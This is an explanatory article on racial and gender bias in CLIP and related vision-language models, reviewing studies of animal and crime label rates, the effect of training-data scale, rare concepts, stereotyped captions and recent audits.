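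Later tests found much lower rates than 14.4%. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) reports the same test on a smaller version of CLIP, which gave animal labels to 0.2% of Black people and 0.2% of White people. *DataComp* (2023) reports at most 0.1% for any group, using models trained on another web collection with faces blurred.

OpenAI had used the larger version, ViT-L/14, according to *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021). In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested a CLIP model of that size on about 11,000 FairFace portraits. The share given animal labels rounded to zero, but 13% received crime labels. Their scoring differed somewhat from OpenAI's. Agarwal and colleagues had warned that results could change with the categories and even with their exact wording.

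A list with almost no labels for people produces the opposite result. For *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Meta had models classify face crops from videos of 5,567 participants in seven countries, using the 1,000 ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if at least three of a model's top five labels were "pig", "cockroach" or any of 18 primates. On average, results were harmful for 72.9% of pictures of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest.

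These rates are high partly because of the scoring. A model that ranked "face" first and "people" second would still count as harmful if the next three labels were monkeys. But the same rule applied to everyone, so it does not explain the gap between skin tones. BLIP-2, a newer model that does better than CLIP on standard tests, had lower rates for both groups, at 44.5% and 6.7%. Its gap was smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio, almost seven to one.

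### From 400 million to 2 billion pairs

OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so researchers often study OpenCLIP, a family of models with the same design. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues compared OpenCLIP models trained on two public web collections: LAION-400M (400 million image-text pairs) and LAION-2B (2 billion).

They used portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Dataset, all with neutral expressions, the same lighting and the same grey T-shirt. The labels were OpenAI's four animal and three crime labels, plus "human being". Models trained on either collection gave hardly anyone an animal label, but they chose "criminal" very often. The table shows how often they gave men that label. The first two models are about a third the size of ViT-L/14. The number after the slash in a model's name is the width, in pixels, of the patches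 it divides a picture into.

| Model | Black men, 400 million | Black men, 2 billion | White men, 400 million | White men, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 99% | 80% | 89% | 33% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89% | 49% | 63% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12% | 77% | 8% | 61% |

With more data, the smaller models labelled fewer men "criminal" and the larger model labelled far more. In ViT-B/32, one of the smaller models, the gap between Black and White men still grew from 10 points to 46, because the rate of "criminal" labels fell much further for White men.

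With a larger training set, only the larger model became more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, although the Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, announced this as a general effect. The increase was partly a switch from one label to another. For Black men, "criminal" rose by about 65 percentage points while "suspicious person" fell by about the same amount, and the share labelled "human being" hardly changed. The larger model became clearly worse for women, with the share labelled "human being" falling by 15 points for Black women, 41 for Latina women and 56 for White women.

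Small changes in the model can cause such swings. If "criminal" and "suspicious person" are the only close candidates, shifting the difference between their similarities by 0.02 can move the probability of "criminal" from 27% to 73%. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels, or a synonym for "human being", could reverse their results. Few captions describe somebody as a "human being", so this label may be at a disadvantage against the other seven.

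The two collections differ in more than size. LAION-400M excludes pairs whose picture and text have a CLIP similarity below 0.3, while the larger collection has a limit of 0.28, which lets in looser matches. The number of training rounds and the batch size may also have differed. A cleaner test would be to train models on different-sized random samples of one collection, as Wang and colleagues did with up to 100 billion pairs.

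Al Sahili and colleagues compared the same two collections using more varied portraits and a measure of racial skew, the average relative difference between groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew for that pair is 0.5. On the FairFace portraits, the larger model gave crime labels to 3% of people with either collection, but its skew rose from 2.76 with the smaller collection to 4.02 with the larger one. The smaller model's skew fell from 1.64 to 1.30. On a second set of pictures, of people in scenes such as offices, skew rose in both models. More data therefore often widened the relative gap but did not generally make crime labels more common.

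### Rare concepts in huge collections

A collection of billions of pictures can still have few examples of a particular thing. For *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), researchers counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animals, objects and activities, appeared in both the pictures and the captions of large web collections. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

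accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose each tenfold increase in examples raises a model's recognition rate for a concept by b = 10 percentage points. A model that recognises a concept 40% of the time with 1,000 examples would then need 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. Making the whole collection five times as large would raise the rate for every concept by about 7 points.

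The formula also implies that enlarging a collection without changing its mix leaves accuracy gaps the same. If one concept has four times as many examples as another of equal difficulty, its accuracy is 6 points higher (10 × log₁₀ 4), whether they have 4,000 and 1,000 examples or 4 million and 1 million. The gap closes only when the common concept nears perfect accuracy. This may be why the difference between rich and poor homes barely changed when Wang and colleagues went from 10 to 100 billion pairs.

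It is also hard to get a different mix by collecting from elsewhere on the web. Concept frequencies in four collections that were gathered and filtered differently had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97.

Udandarao and colleagues trained models on 30 million artificial pictures with a different mix of concepts, and these models were again worse at recognising concepts that were rarer in their training data. This makes it less likely that rare things are simply harder to recognise, in the way that a wormsnake is easier to confuse with something else than a dog is. The pattern also held after they removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests.

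They then tested 40 models on 290 of the rarest concepts. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but the gap was smaller for larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point they gained on ImageNet. The study did not cover groups of people, and a model can learn much about one group's faces from another's, so the formula may exaggerate how much having few images of a group affects accuracy for that group.

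### Stereotypes in the captions

A group can be rare in a dataset and still appear too often alongside certain words. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find nearly 200 million people in the LAION-400M dataset and estimate how a viewer would perceive their sex and race. The software found no visible cue to race for more than half of them. It classified about 28% as White, roughly four times the share it classified as Black.

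The team then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Among the pictures with such words, the share showing Black people was 51% higher than in the whole collection, the share showing Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, and the share showing White people was 22% lower. Pictures of Black people therefore had crime words in their captions nearly twice as often as pictures of White people (1.51 / 0.78). Some of the people shown may be victims, police officers or actors rather than criminals, but CLIP learns only that the picture and the words go together.

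More data reduces the problem of missing examples but can make a stereotype easier to learn. Suppose captions contain crime words for 2% of the pictures of one group and 1% of another's. With 1,000 pictures of each group, the training data would include about 20 such captions for the first and 10 for the second, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 of each, the counts would be about 2,000 and 1,000, and the pattern would be unmistakable. Adding more pictures from the same source won't remove it, even if the groups are equally common. Developers would have to change which captions go with which people.

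There is good evidence that models absorb such patterns for gender. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often men and women appeared with more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor". A straight line fitted to these counts explained 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For race, the result was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues studied 131 CLIP models and also found that the training data predicts a model's bias (*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*).

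CLIP also associates some labels with marks drawn on a picture, regardless of who is in it. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) reports that drawing a circle around a person made CLIP more likely to label them "missing person" or "suspected murderer". The researchers suspect that CLIP's training data included police footage and missing-person notices in which somebody had marked a face.

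Models trained on larger collections may also learn subtler prejudices. People tend to judge whether strangers are trustworthy from their faces, though faces are a poor guide. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that the more data a CLIP model had trained on, the more closely the structure of its judgements of faces resembled that of human judgements.

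### Audits of 2025 and 2026

Al Sahili and colleagues audited six models in 2025 and found that animal labels had become rare, at 1% or less of all portraits, but the models still gave crime labels to between 3% and 13%. The animal figure is an average over all races, so it could hide a higher rate for one group.

Their audit also tested a correction that removes information about race and sex from the text side of the model. In the larger CLIP model, it cut racial skew on crime labels from 5.28 to 0.98, but the share of people given a crime label rose from 13% to 30%. The groups became more equal largely because CLIP labelled more people as criminals, an effect known as levelling down.

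Adding languages may not help either, although keeping only English captions is known to widen the gap between rich and poor homes. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested four multilingual models and reported results that contradict the idea that multilingual training reduces bias.

Many newer vision-language models write their own descriptions of a picture, so users no longer need to supply a list. This makes the models' stereotypes harder to count. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares four such models on near-identical pictures of Black and white men and women. The models' answers to direct questions about crime did not differ significantly by race. But when the models wrote freely about one scenario, all four used crime-related words for the Black man, three did for the white man, and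 none did for the white woman.

A model can also produce an animal label without being given a list to choose from. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation*, a master's thesis at Hofstra University, Mithila (2026) asked a small version of Google's Gemma 3 for neutral, factual descriptions of pictures at several angles. When one portrait was upright, Gemma correctly described a deeply wrinkled elderly man. It described "a very old proboscis monkey" when the portrait was turned 90 degrees and a gorilla when it was upside down.

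This image shows only that the error can still happen. Mithila tested nine pictures and included this one because it had already produced the error, so the result does not measure how often Gemma makes the mistake. Gemma did not mistake any of the other people in the test for an animal. The experiment did not compare racial groups, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

The cause may be a domain shift, since most portraits on the web are upright. In a separate experiment, Mithila trained another model, LLaVA-1.5, on 24 examples that included rotated pictures, and its descriptions then stayed the same at every angle. To test whether such errors affect some groups more than others, a tester would have to choose many portraits from each group without knowing how the model had described them, then rotate them.
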